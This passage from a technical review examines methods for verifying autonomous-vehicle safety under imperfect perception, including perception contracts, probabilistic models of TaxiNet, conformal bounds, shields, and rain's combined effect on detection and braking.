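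Miao and colleagues express the whole procedure in one equation:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h\*( C( M⁻¹( h( x(t), e ) ) ) ) ) )

The perception system h, which here includes the camera, produces an estimate. M⁻¹ turns this estimate into a set of candidate states, and C picks the riskiest one from which safe driving is still possible. The controller g then acts on the percept values that a perfect observer h\* would report for that state. The environment e appears only in h, so the rain in this experiment affects perception but not the car's grip.

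Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network to produce the candidates directly. They did not write down a contract and invert it, as the name suggests, because the calculation would have been too complex. This kind of network draws its internal weights at random from a learned distribution, so running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a range of answers, where an ordinary network would give only one. The data consisted of about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving, in 20 kinds of weather and on three road layouts.

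The estimates include the offset, the heading error and the distance to the car ahead. Miao and colleagues compare the candidates using a risk score that rises as the car gets closer to the lane edge or the car ahead, or as its heading gets closer to a right angle to the lane.

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe drives safe. Those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than the same drives with perfect perception, with increases from 1.0% to 5.2%. The nine clear-weather drives remained safe and had a similar delay of about 2.6%. Miao and colleagues take the small delay as a sign that the correction interferes little, but a car can steer too sharply and still arrive on time. In the one drive for which they show the steering, the corrected commands mostly matched those with perfect perception, but the car steered much harder on one stretch where the curve tightened slightly.

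Miao and colleagues posted the paper on a preprint server in September 2026, but an anonymous version with the same results was online by September 2024. The experiment is therefore at least two years old and tested perception networks from that time.

### Why 12 drives still failed

In the 12 failed drives, the true state was sometimes missing from the candidates, so the guarantee did not apply. This probably does not explain why these drives failed while 33 others succeeded. The miss rate on new data was 8.8%, so the true state was very likely missing at times in many of the successful drives too.

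The results also depended strongly on the controller, although every controller used the same perception networks, roads and weather. Nine failures occurred with a controller that steers towards a point further along the road, three with a version of the Stanley controller and none with a simplified geometric one. Some controllers may tolerate a missing state better than others or keep the car in positions where the candidates are more reliable. The paper does not test either explanation.

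The theorem also requires that any command safe for a riskier state also be safe for every less risky one. This is hard to achieve in a lane, which has two edges. If perception reports that the car is centred, the candidate states may extend equally far to the left and right. Steering right protects a car near the left edge but could push a car near the right edge out of the lane. Picking the single riskiest candidate works best when all the plausible dangers require the same response.

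Speed causes a similar difficulty. The risk score that Miao and colleagues use to choose the riskiest state ignores the speed of both cars. A slow car ahead therefore scores no higher than a fast one at the same distance, although a command that is safe behind the fast car may lead to a collision with the slow one. The controller does have a separate emergency-braking rule.

An earlier quadcopter experiment included velocity as an input. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to predict a region that should contain a landing pad's true position, given the pad's estimated position and the quadcopter's own position, velocity and orientation. A motion-capture system supplied the true values. If the region was too large for a safe landing, the quadcopter moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared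 with one in ten when it trusted each estimate almost completely. A car on a motorway has less opportunity to measure again, because at 30 metres per second and twenty frames per second it travels 1.5 metres between frames.

In the same experiment, the network's predictions became less reliable when a hidden condition changed after training. The main source of error was a time lag between the camera and the motion-capture system. With the same camera setting as in training, the true position was outside the predicted region in 0.19% of measurements. When the researchers increased the lag by enlarging the camera's image buffer step by step, the share rose to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and finally 11.05%. The network had learned how large the errors were under one setting and could not detect that the setting had changed.

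*ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses this weakness by measuring, while the system is running, how uncertain the perception system is about an unfamiliar image. When the uncertainty is higher, the method widens the error margin, which makes the controller more cautious. It doesn't need new ground truth or advance knowledge of how conditions will change, but the evidence for its safety is empirical. The margin could still be too small if the network is wrong about a wet road and its measured uncertainty is low.

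## What changes when hidden conditions are treated as probabilities?

A perception contract gives a yes-or-no result. If the network breaks the contract anywhere the car can go, as LaneNet did near the edge of the lane, the result doesn't show how often the car will leave its lane. Watson and colleagues give this as a reason for using probabilities. The goal then changes from proving that the car is safe in every condition to putting an upper limit on the probability that it is unsafe.

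Such a guarantee needs a time limit. An inductive invariant holds forever, but a car that fails with probability 0.001 on every stretch of road has a 63% chance of failing somewhere in 1,000 stretches. Over an unlimited run the probability of failure is often one, as Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Verifiers therefore fix a number of steps H and look for the smallest limit β that they can prove:

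P(the car becomes unsafe within H steps) ≤ β

### From a table of mistakes to a Markov chain

TaxiNet, the network that guides aircraft along taxiways, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Watson and colleagues divide distances of up to 8 metres on either side into five bins and headings of up to 35° either way into three, giving 15 states. They count an aircraft that exceeds either limit as failed from then on.

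They then run the network on images for which they know the true state and count its outputs. The resulting table, with a row for each true state and a column for each output, is a confusion matrix. Dividing every count by the total of its row gives a probabilistic abstraction:

α(y | s) = (images taken in state s with output y) / (all images taken in state s)

This table stands in for the camera and the network together, so the size of the network no longer matters. The rest of the loop is ordinary software and physics. In state s the network outputs y with probability α(y | s), the controller g responds with the command g(y), and the dynamics f move the aircraft to the state f(s, g(y)). Several outputs may lead to the same next state s′, so their probabilities add up:

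P(s → s′) = sum of α(y | s) over all outputs y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can use it to compute the probability that the aircraft will fail within a given number of steps.

The chain draws each perception output independently, but real errors often persist across frames. Suppose a car leaves its lane if perception misses a line in three successive frames, and perception misses the line in 5% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability of missing it in three given successive frames is 0.0125%. If worn paint causes every miss and each worn patch spans many frames, the probability is close to 5%, about 400 times higher. A persistent hidden condition can therefore make the chain's results far too optimistic unless the model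 includes that condition.

### Separate tables for light and dark

Earlier work on TaxiNet built one table from all of Boeing's images. Watson and colleagues build separate tables for bright and dark images, because the network gets the heading right in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

The kind of mistake changes as well. For an aircraft that is centred and aligned, the part of the bright table printed in the paper contains 964 correct outputs and 74 with only the heading wrong. The printed part of the dark table contains 499 correct outputs and 635 with a wrong heading, 621 of which are off to the same side. One-sided errors are worse for the controller than scattered ones because needless turns in one direction add up instead of cancelling.

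An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when a verifier mixes the two sets. A vehicle fails with probability 0.001 on each bright stretch of road and 0.05 on each dark one. The verifier's data contain three bright stretches for every dark one, so the pooled failure rate is (3 × 0.001 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.01325 per stretch. At that rate, the vehicle would have a 5.2% chance of failing at least once over any four stretches.

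| Journey of four stretches | True failure probability | Pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Four bright | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three bright, one dark | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Four dark | 18.5% | 5.2% |

The pooled rate is about right for a journey with the same mix of conditions as the data, but it understates the risk by a factor of three and a half for a journey made entirely at night.

For a whole fleet, the pooled rate is nearly right over four stretches but much too high over 40. Suppose a quarter of the vehicles drive only in the dark and the others only in the light. Over four stretches, 4.9% of the vehicles fail. Over 40 stretches, 25% fail, but the pooled rate gives 41%. It is too high because failures are concentrated among the vehicles that drive in the dark, and a vehicle that has already failed cannot fail again.

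### Conditions in any order

Watson and colleagues call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario. For TaxiNet, each scenario is 20 steps of bright or dark taxiing. They compute a summary of each scenario with two parts. The list b gives the probability of failing during the scenario from each starting state, and the table A gives the probability of surviving and ending in each state. For one scenario followed by another, the failure probabilities are

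b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. The paper illustrates this with a system that has two safe states. From state 1 it fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2 it fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice, it fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

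Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, and combining them into longer sequences took almost no extra time. The table gives the failure probability over two scenarios. Each column describes where the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting. A solver assigns the remaining 10% to whichever states make failure most likely.

| Lighting | Centred and aligned | Within 4.8 m of the centre line | At the far right |
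|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

For an aircraft that starts centred and aligned, the pooled model estimates a risk ten times that in two bright scenarios and little more than half that in two dark ones. It also unrealistically allows the light to switch between day and night at every step.

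The order of the scenarios also matters, especially in the middle column. This is likely because the controller can straighten out a badly placed aircraft in good light before darkness falls, whereas an aircraft that starts in the dark may fail before the light improves.

Designers often don't know the order in advance, so Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers all orders. It requires a condition φ on the aircraft's possible starting states. From any start that satisfies φ, every type of scenario must fail with probability at most ε, and the aircraft that survive must satisfy φ again. Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with probability at most

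1 − (1 − ε)^k

The condition φ serves as an inductive invariant, except that it constrains probabilities instead of individual states. In the two-state example, φ can require that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The paper gives 0.15 as the limit ε for this case. But a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7 fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, so ε must be at least 0.17.

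For TaxiNet in any mixture of light and dark, the researchers found a suitable φ with ε = 0.306, which limits the failure probability to 52% over two scenarios and 77% over four. For bright scenarios alone they could use ε = 0.01, which limits it to 9.6% over ten. The rule is loose because it applies the worst scenario's rate to every scenario. In the invented example, it would give 18.5% for any four stretches, even if only one were dark.

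The second case study models an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straights. The car fails if it hits a wall or does not finish a segment within 30 steps. If it is likely to start in the middle and facing forwards, its probability of failure is at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. It never fails on straights, however many there are. A right turn, two straights and a left turn give 51.4%, which is worse than four left turns. The paper does not explain this, but the car may well leave the straights badly positioned for a left turn.

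For tracks that contain all three types of segment, the rule that covers segments in any order needs ε = 0.74 and is useless after two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13, which still allows a failure probability of 43% over four segments. The exact calculation for a right turn, two straights and another right turn gives 6.0%.

Unlike the lighting in the TaxiNet study, the type of segment affects how the car's position changes as well as what its sensor detects, so the method can represent a condition that affects both. But the racing car's controller always has information about which segment the car is on, while a car on a possibly slippery road has no such information about the surface.

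Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution because both models are coarse. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute figures. If the network broke a contract on both left and right turns, checking the contract would only show that both fail. With these results, a designer could see that left turns are worse and run the car clockwise until they improve.

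### When the table itself is uncertain

The counts in a confusion matrix come from a limited number of images. If a network makes a certain mistake in 2 of 100 images, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, but the usual 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Whether a system looks safe over many steps can depend on which end of that interval is used.

Peper and colleagues replace the single probabilities in the model with intervals, which makes it an interval Markov decision process. The model checker then uses the most harmful probabilities inside those intervals. The guarantee is that, with, say, 95% confidence in the data, the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − β.

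The researchers tried this on a simulated agent that crosses a square of 12 by 12 units towards a target whose position it can only estimate. It has to come within 2 units of the target in 100 steps without touching the far walls. They divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of 69% from the far corner and 84% from a point close to the target. The agent never failed in four sets of 1,000 test runs, so the guarantee is correct but very cautious.

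The guarantee is conservative partly because the model has to treat every position in a tile alike. When Peper and colleagues reduced the tile width from 1 unit to half a unit, the guaranteed probability rose from 3.6% to 99.98%. The 99.98% figure is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% they report elsewhere for tiles of the same size, and they do not explain the difference.

Peper and colleagues' second test uses the toy car that has to climb a hill, with 1,008 tiles for position and speed. For two starting points, they guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps. At its starting speed, the car was only about three or four steps from the goal in both cases. They name the size of the models as the method's main limitation.

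Because this design makes speed part of the car's state, the model needs no assumption about how often the car drives fast. It tracks speed from step to step and uses probabilities only for the camera's errors.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the verification of interval models to richer requirements, such as returning to the lane centre again and again. The problem becomes harder, and resembles a game, when an interval starts at zero, because the event may then be impossible. This applies to any perception error that has not yet occurred in the data but cannot be ruled out.

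### Testing the model in a new environment

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two changes that can occur after a table of perception error rates is made. A new controller may take the car to different positions, but a table with a separate row for each state stays accurate because the error rates within each row don't change. A new environment may change those error rates, as nightfall does for TaxiNet, and make the table inaccurate.

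To test for the second problem, Peper and colleagues use new data for which they know the true states. For each state, they first treat all possible sets of output probabilities as equally likely, then update this belief with the network's outputs in the new environment. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated belief and count how many lie inside the old intervals. If 780 out of 1,000 do, the model fits that state with 78% confidence. The safety guarantee then holds in the new environment with the model's overall confidence.

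In the test with the moving agent, four data sets from the original environment scored between 65% and 78%. Ten data sets from environments with a constant error in the estimated target position all scored zero. The agent's real success rate in those environments ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%, so rejecting them was correct.

The test was also easy, because even the smallest of the ten errors, at 2.45 units, exceeded the target's 2-unit radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller errors because they could not be sure whether those environments still fitted the model. A road slightly darker than the training data would probably be one of these unclear cases.

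The scores are medians over all states, so up to half of the states may fit less well. The theorem requires the model to fit in every state at once. With 576 independent states, even 99.9% confidence in each would give only 56% for all of them together. The original intervals seem to have a similar gap, because the printed algorithm divides the permitted error among the outputs of one state but not among the states. Their 95% confidence therefore appears to apply to each state separately. The median is still a reasonable warning signal, but it doesn't measure confidence in the whole model, which the theorem requires.

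### Error bounds from calibration drives

Conformal prediction avoids tables altogether. A verifier records the largest perception error in each of 99 drives, sorts the 99 values and takes the 95th smallest. On a new drive, the error stays below this bound with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for N drives and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the value in position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

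The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the drives was equally likely. This requirement is not met if, for example, the new drive is rainy and the 99 before it were dry.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over drives. If one drive in twenty is rainy, a bound can fail on every rainy drive and still meet the guarantee by holding on every dry one. As *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) explains, the 95% is also an average over the possible sets of calibration drives, so an unlucky set can give a bound that holds less often. That paper uses a stricter guarantee, which attaches a stated confidence to the particular bound computed from one calibration set.

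A single bound for all situations has to be large enough for the worst of them. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the car's possible states into regions and compute a bound for each. They allow at most a 5% chance of breaking any bound during a drive, and split that 5% among the regions. With seven equal shares, each region gets about 0.7%. A search program places the borders between regions so that the bounds are tight in the states where the car spends most of its time and in those it passes through early in the drive, because early uncertainty grows with every later step.

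Next they calculate every state the car could reach if perception made the worst errors the bounds allow. The car stays within these reachable sets for the whole drive with a probability of at least 95%. If the sets never touch a wall, the car is safe with at least that probability. The result is more useful when the sets are smaller.

They compared their method with one that lets the bound vary with time instead of state. For the hill-climbing car, their method with seven regions produced sets with a total width of 4.360, 21% less than the best time-based result of 5.508, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the sets were far larger than the time-based ones, so the gain depends on dividing the states finely enough.

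For a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner, the improvement was small. The total area fell about 0.5%, from 2.469 square metres with time-based bounds to 2.456 with region-based ones. The region-based bounds guaranteed a distance of 20.95 centimetres from the wall, compared with 19.99 for the best time-based result. On test drives, the region-based bounds held 97.5% of the time, while the time-based bounds behind the 2.469 figure held 94.6%, just under the target.

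Blur can make errors grow with speed, but Geng and colleagues defined the regions by position only in both experiments. They kept the racing car's throttle constant and modelled its tyres as never slipping. A verifier could add speed as another dimension. Regions for wetness would have the same problem as separate contracts for grip, because the car may lack the information to determine which one applies.

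In the hill-climbing experiment, the researchers trained the network on sharp images but calibrated the bounds and tested the network on blurred ones. The paper calls this change between training and testing a distribution shift. The result shows that conformal prediction can produce valid bounds for a network in conditions it was not trained for, if someone first collects calibration drives in those conditions.

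### Blocking unsafe actions

Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction while the vehicle is moving. The network outputs a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, and a program called a shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. Miao and colleagues' correction program responds only to the riskiest candidate. The shield's stricter rule keeps the vehicle from crossing one edge of the lane while steering away from the other, but it sometimes permits no action, which leaves the vehicle stuck.

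The researchers tested the conformal shield on a simulated taxiway, using 5,500 camera images and a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They compared it with an ordinary shield, which uses only the network's single best estimate. The conformal shield generally made failure less likely. With 95% sets, the robot rarely got stuck and completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Getting stuck may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and take another picture, but a car on a motorway has fewer options.

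The paper proves a limit on the failure probability only for a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If the shield allows a risk of at most λ for each action, the failure probability over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. With the strictest setting in the experiments, λ = 0.1, this limit is 96% after 30 steps, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. For imperfect perception, the paper leaves even a guarantee about single actions to future work. Such a guarantee is difficult because the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images its camera takes, so the calibration images no longer represent them.

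Scarbro and Mangal's later shield removes this difficulty by estimating error rates separately for each state, with intervals as in the work of Peper and colleagues. The shield tracks how likely the vehicle is to be in each state, given all observations so far. It allows an action only if the action is acceptable with a high enough probability for all error rates inside the intervals, even if the rates change from one step to the next. The guarantee holds over a limited number of steps. On the largest of their four test problems, the full calculation was too slow, and the faster version they used instead lacks the guarantee.

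### Nobody knows how often it will rain

All these probabilities describe conditions like those in the data. To predict how often a fleet will fail next year, a verifier also needs to know how much of the driving will be in the dark or rain. If the share of dark stretches in the invented example could be anything from 10% to 50%, the failure probability over four stretches lies between 2.3% and 9.8%. Statisticians can reweight conformal bounds for a new mix of conditions, but *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes that this requires known likelihood ratios. These are measures of how often each situation occurs in the new setting relative to the old one, and a verifier who is unsure of next year's conditions doesn't know them.

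It is also hard to guess which changes matter. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a simple program that predicts where road users will be a few seconds later by assuming constant speed and direction. In both Boston and Singapore, 90% of the program's errors were below about 24 metres. But a change from straight driving to turning raised the 90% bound from 20.2 to 29.7 metres.

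The rule for scenarios in any order is a partial answer, because it doesn't require knowing how often each condition occurs. It uses measurable probabilities for the network's errors within each condition and, like a contract, covers every possible sequence of conditions. This combination is sensible, but it makes the results conservative again, as a contract does, and the any-order results for TaxiNet and the racing car are too weak to support deploying either system. The rule also covers only the listed conditions. Watson and colleagues assume that an expert can name all the conditions and supply images for each, and they leave gradual changes such as dusk to future work.

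Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, look for something the vehicle can observe in place of the hidden condition. They plan routes among moving pedestrians or cars whose behaviour depends on factors that the vehicle cannot see. Traffic density or road visibility serves as a stand-in. For each observed value, a generative model produces artificial calibration data, from which the planner computes its error bounds. Because the artificial data will not match reality exactly, the planner widens the bounds:

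robust bound = ordinary bound + margin for a shift of size r

The widened bound holds for every environment that differs from the calibration data by at most r, however often each one occurs. In simulation, using this bound led to fewer safety violations than using a fixed set of calibration data. The verifier still has to choose r, and cannot determine from data on past conditions how much a new condition will differ from them.

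## What happens when one condition worsens both perception and vehicle control?

Rain and high speed can each make perception less accurate and the car harder to control. If the same condition raises both the rate of perception errors and the chance that an error does harm, a verifier who multiplies the averages of the two will underestimate the risk, because many of the errors happen when they are most likely to do harm.

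### Multiplying two averages

The figures in this example are invented. Roads are dry 90% of the time, and wet roads make both misreadings and their consequences worse.

| | Dry | Wet | Average over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that perception misreads | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Misreadings that lead to a lane departure | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Situations that end in a lane departure | 0.01% | 5% | 0.509% |

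The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.509%. The product of the two averages is 1.9% × 5.9% = 0.112%, about 4.5 times too low. Statisticians call the difference the covariance of the two rates:

0.9 × 0.1 × (10% − 1%) × (50% − 1%) = 0.397%

If wetness affected only perception or only control, one of the brackets would be zero and the product would be right.

The calculation goes wrong because the 5.9% chance that a misreading leads to a lane departure is averaged over driving time, while 53% of misreadings happen on wet roads. Averaged over misreadings, the chance is 26.8%, so the true rate is 1.9% × 26.8%. Two teams can easily make this mistake if one measures how often perception errs on a representative set of images and the other adds artificial errors to a representative set of simulated drives. Each average is correct, but multiplying them gives the wrong rate. Separating the error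 rates for wet and dry roads helps only if the chance of harm is separated too.

A test on dry roads alone would give 0.01%, about 51 times too low, although dry roads make up 90% of the driving.

Multiplying the average error rate by the average harm per error can also overstate the risk. If perception errs mostly in slow, dense traffic, where other cars hide the lane markings but a small drift does little harm, the covariance between errors and harm is negative. Testers therefore have to measure this covariance.

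### Recognising a stop sign in time

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, judge perception by whether it recognises a stop sign while the car can still stop. They calculate stopping distance by adding the distance the car covers during a one-second reaction time to its braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed and shrinks as grip increases.

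| Speed | Friction coefficient | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 0.75 (dry asphalt) | 5.8 m |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0.75 (dry asphalt) | 19.8 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 0.75 (dry asphalt) | 25.8 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 0.25 (wet asphalt) | 50.7 m |

The wet value is pessimistic. With a coefficient of 0.4, the same formula gives 36.7 metres.

Five object detectors process each image: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. Each outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that it has found a stop sign, and a value below 0.20 counts as zero. The mean of the five must reach 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign. It must then stay at or above that level, because a car might stop braking if the sign seemed to disappear.

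The researchers ran 972 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with different amounts of cloud, rain and fog, different sun positions, and objects that partly hid the sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and altered signs. The simulated car always drove at 30 mph. In clear weather with nothing in the way, mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance, which the simulations set at 25.55 metres. The next table shows four cases in which a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

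| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | Almost 0 | 13.5 m |
| Day, heavy rain | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, heavy rain | Almost 0 | 12.5 m |
| Night, cloud, rain and fog | Almost 0 | 11–12 m |

All four cases fail, and the ambulance is the main reason. On the rainy night, confidence also rose to 0.68 and fell to 0.55 before recovering. With a tree in front of the sign, full rain and dense fog, confidence was 0.70 at the stopping distance and did not stay above 0.75 until the car was about 8 metres away. A sign with altered colours and texture had the same effect in perfect weather.

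In daylight, rain shortened the recognition distance by about two metres, but it lengthens the stopping distance by 25 metres according to the formula in Vassilev and colleagues' paper. They nevertheless apply the dry stopping distance to every simulated run, including the rainy ones. A sign recognised at 30 metres in heavy rain would therefore pass, although the car would need 50.7 metres to stop. They report no simulated confidence values beyond 43.55 metres, so we cannot tell from the results whether any rainy run would pass if the wet stopping distance were used.

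The daylight cases show how much each effect of rain lowers the allowed speed. With dry grip and recognition at 13.5 metres, the formula allows 31 km/h. Shortening the recognition distance to 11.5 metres alone lowers this to 27 km/h, and wet grip alone lowers it to 22 km/h. Both together lower it to just under 20 km/h.

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, the detectors recognised the sign from about 28 metres, and the car needed 5.8 metres to stop. At 25 mph, they recognised it from only about 13 metres, and the car needed 19.8. Neither the shorter recognition distance nor the longer stopping distance would have caused this failure on its own, since the slow car could have stopped within 13 metres and the fast one within 28. Even at 10 mph, the confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres before the sign and then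 recovered.

With only one run at each speed, a small difference in where the person stood could explain the later recognition. The simulations cannot show whether it does, because CARLA's camera images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur.

### From viewing distance to safe speed

*Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (Guo, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft, combines perception and grip, unlike the NIST simulations. It measures how far away a detector can recognise a parked car in simulated weather, then looks up the highest speed at which a car could brake within that distance.

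In towns that were not in its training data, a detector trained on bad weather recognised the car from 53 metres in light rain and 34 metres in heavy rain. Guo sets the friction coefficient at 0.6 for dry roads and 0.4 for rainy ones. On a flat road, ordinary braking physics then gives these speeds:

| Friction coefficient | Recognition at 53 m | Recognition at 34 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 km/h | 72 km/h |
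| 0.4 | 73 km/h | 59 km/h |

The two effects are about equally large here. The speeds are optimistic because the car is assumed to brake as soon as it could recognise the obstacle. With a reaction time of one second, the 59 km/h falls to 46 km/h.

Averages are misleading here too. At 70 km/h, braking takes 32 metres with the higher friction and 48 metres with the lower. If the worse combination of recognition distance and friction occurs 10% of the time, the average recognition distance exceeds the average braking distance by 17 metres, even though the braking distance in heavy rain is 14 metres longer than the recognition distance.

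Guo's own speed limits seem to hide the combined effect of rain and darkness in this way. They use a single recognition distance for heavy rain, apparently for both day and night, but the thesis reports that the distance falls to 20–30 metres on rainy nights. At 20 metres, the permitted speed would be 45 km/h instead of 59 km/h.

The thesis also gives a reason not to apply the NIST distances to cars designed for bad weather. All five NIST detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. In the thesis, a detector trained only on COCO recognised the parked car from 36 metres on average, while the weather-trained detector recognised it from 51 metres in new towns and 60 in familiar ones.

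### Overlooked hazards at intersections

The same perception failure can also matter more in one traffic situation than in another. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) calculates accident probabilities for a car that moves at random between eight states. Each state combines three conditions: whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster than 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The paper calls the first condition the "road condition", but the model does not include wetness.

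When a hazard appears, perception may briefly miss it, for 0.8 seconds on average in fast driving between intersections. Late detection can lead to an accident, which counts as serious at high speed and minor at low speed. The table gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. The driving policy is the software that decides how to respond to a detected hazard.

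| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | About 0.01% | About 0.01% |
| Driving policy, at a rate of 10⁻⁵, with perfect perception | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

At high speed, overlooked hazards add more risk between intersections than at them, while at low speed they add more risk at intersections. Popov and colleagues therefore advise developers to improve perception first for fast driving between intersections. How often each situation occurs probably explains much of the difference in risk. In the recordings of human driving used to build the model, drivers went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and twice within one.

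The absolute probabilities depend on how often an overlooked hazard is assumed to cause a serious accident. If the car met only ten hazards an hour at high speed, it would meet 91,000 in 9,100 hours and overlook 91 of them at the higher failure rate. A serious-accident probability of 0.1% would then mean that about one overlooked hazard in 91,000 ends in a serious accident. Many of these hazards are ordinary braking events, so a low figure is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Popov and colleagues concede that such accident rates may be impossible to measure accurately, and they try different values instead.

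They also find that accidents requiring both a perception failure and a driving-policy failure are rare, because the two seldom coincide. In their model, late detection can make a policy failure more likely, but no condition, such as rain, makes both kinds of failure more frequent. The model could therefore underestimate how often they coincide, for the same reason that the product of averages does.

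### Does lane detection improve above 80 km/h?

Chaudhary (2021), in *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System*, tested two production cars on Dutch provincial roads. In one car, lane detection improved at higher speeds, although blur would be expected to make it worse. The other car detected the lane almost everywhere.

The table shows how often the first car detected the lane on road sections of about 100 metres. The last column compares the odds of detection with those below 60 km/h, using a regression that adjusts for lane width, line type, how well the lines reflect light, weather, lighting, and whether a barrier or strip divides the road.

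| Speed | Sections | Lane detected | Adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 km/h | 274 | 30% | 1 |
| 60–80 km/h | 1,422 | 56% | 3.4 |
| 80–90 km/h | 304 | 67% | 2.5 |
| Above 90 km/h | 154 | 100% | No usable estimate |

After the adjustment, detection is no better at 80 to 90 km/h than at 60 to 80, so the type of road seems to explain the advantage at 80 to 90. Divided roads and lanes wider than 3 metres made detection more likely, and cars presumably drive faster there. Above 90 km/h, the car detected the lane in every section, so the regression has no failures to compare and cannot separate the effect of speed from that of road type. Below 60 km/h, detection remains worse after the adjustment, perhaps because of features of slow roads that the regression leaves out.

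The measurement is indirect because it records what the dashboard displayed. The car seemed to reject lanes narrower than 3 metres even when the paint was clearly visible, and Chaudhary suspects that the manufacturer wanted to restrict the system to larger roads. A "not detected" result may therefore sometimes mean that the system was not available on that road. Neighbouring sections also resemble each other, so the 2,154 sections provide less evidence than 2,154 independent tests would. The study is not good evidence that speed helps a camera, and it does not rule out that blur harms one.

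The evidence on rain is also mixed. The car detected lanes less often on wet roads than on dry ones, but more often while rain was falling. Only 3.5% of the data was recorded in falling rain. Chaudhary's regression cannot show whether weather matters, because the standard errors of its weather estimates exceed 5,000, yet Chaudhary concludes from it that weather has no significant effect. In an earlier field test that Chaudhary reviews, wet pavement made little difference, but all three cars lost the lane markings in heavy rain.

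The results for lane position are clearer. On straight roads, both cars drove further off centre and wandered more when the road was wet or rain was falling. One of them still detected the lane almost everywhere, so the detection rate does not capture the full effect of rain. Less accurate estimates of lane position are a more likely cause than reduced grip, since small corrections on a straight road need little grip, but the study measured neither.

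### What safety bodies test

In 2021, the American motoring club AAA tested driver assistance in simulated rain. Rain had a larger effect than the other conditions tested, which included insects and dirt, according to AAA's *Rained Out*. Automotive Fleet's *Lane Keeping Assistance Fails 69% of Time When Tested in Simulated Rainfall* reports that cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. These results are too old to describe current cars, but they show how much a modest increase in speed can matter in the same weather. They do not separate the effect of late detection from that of longer braking.

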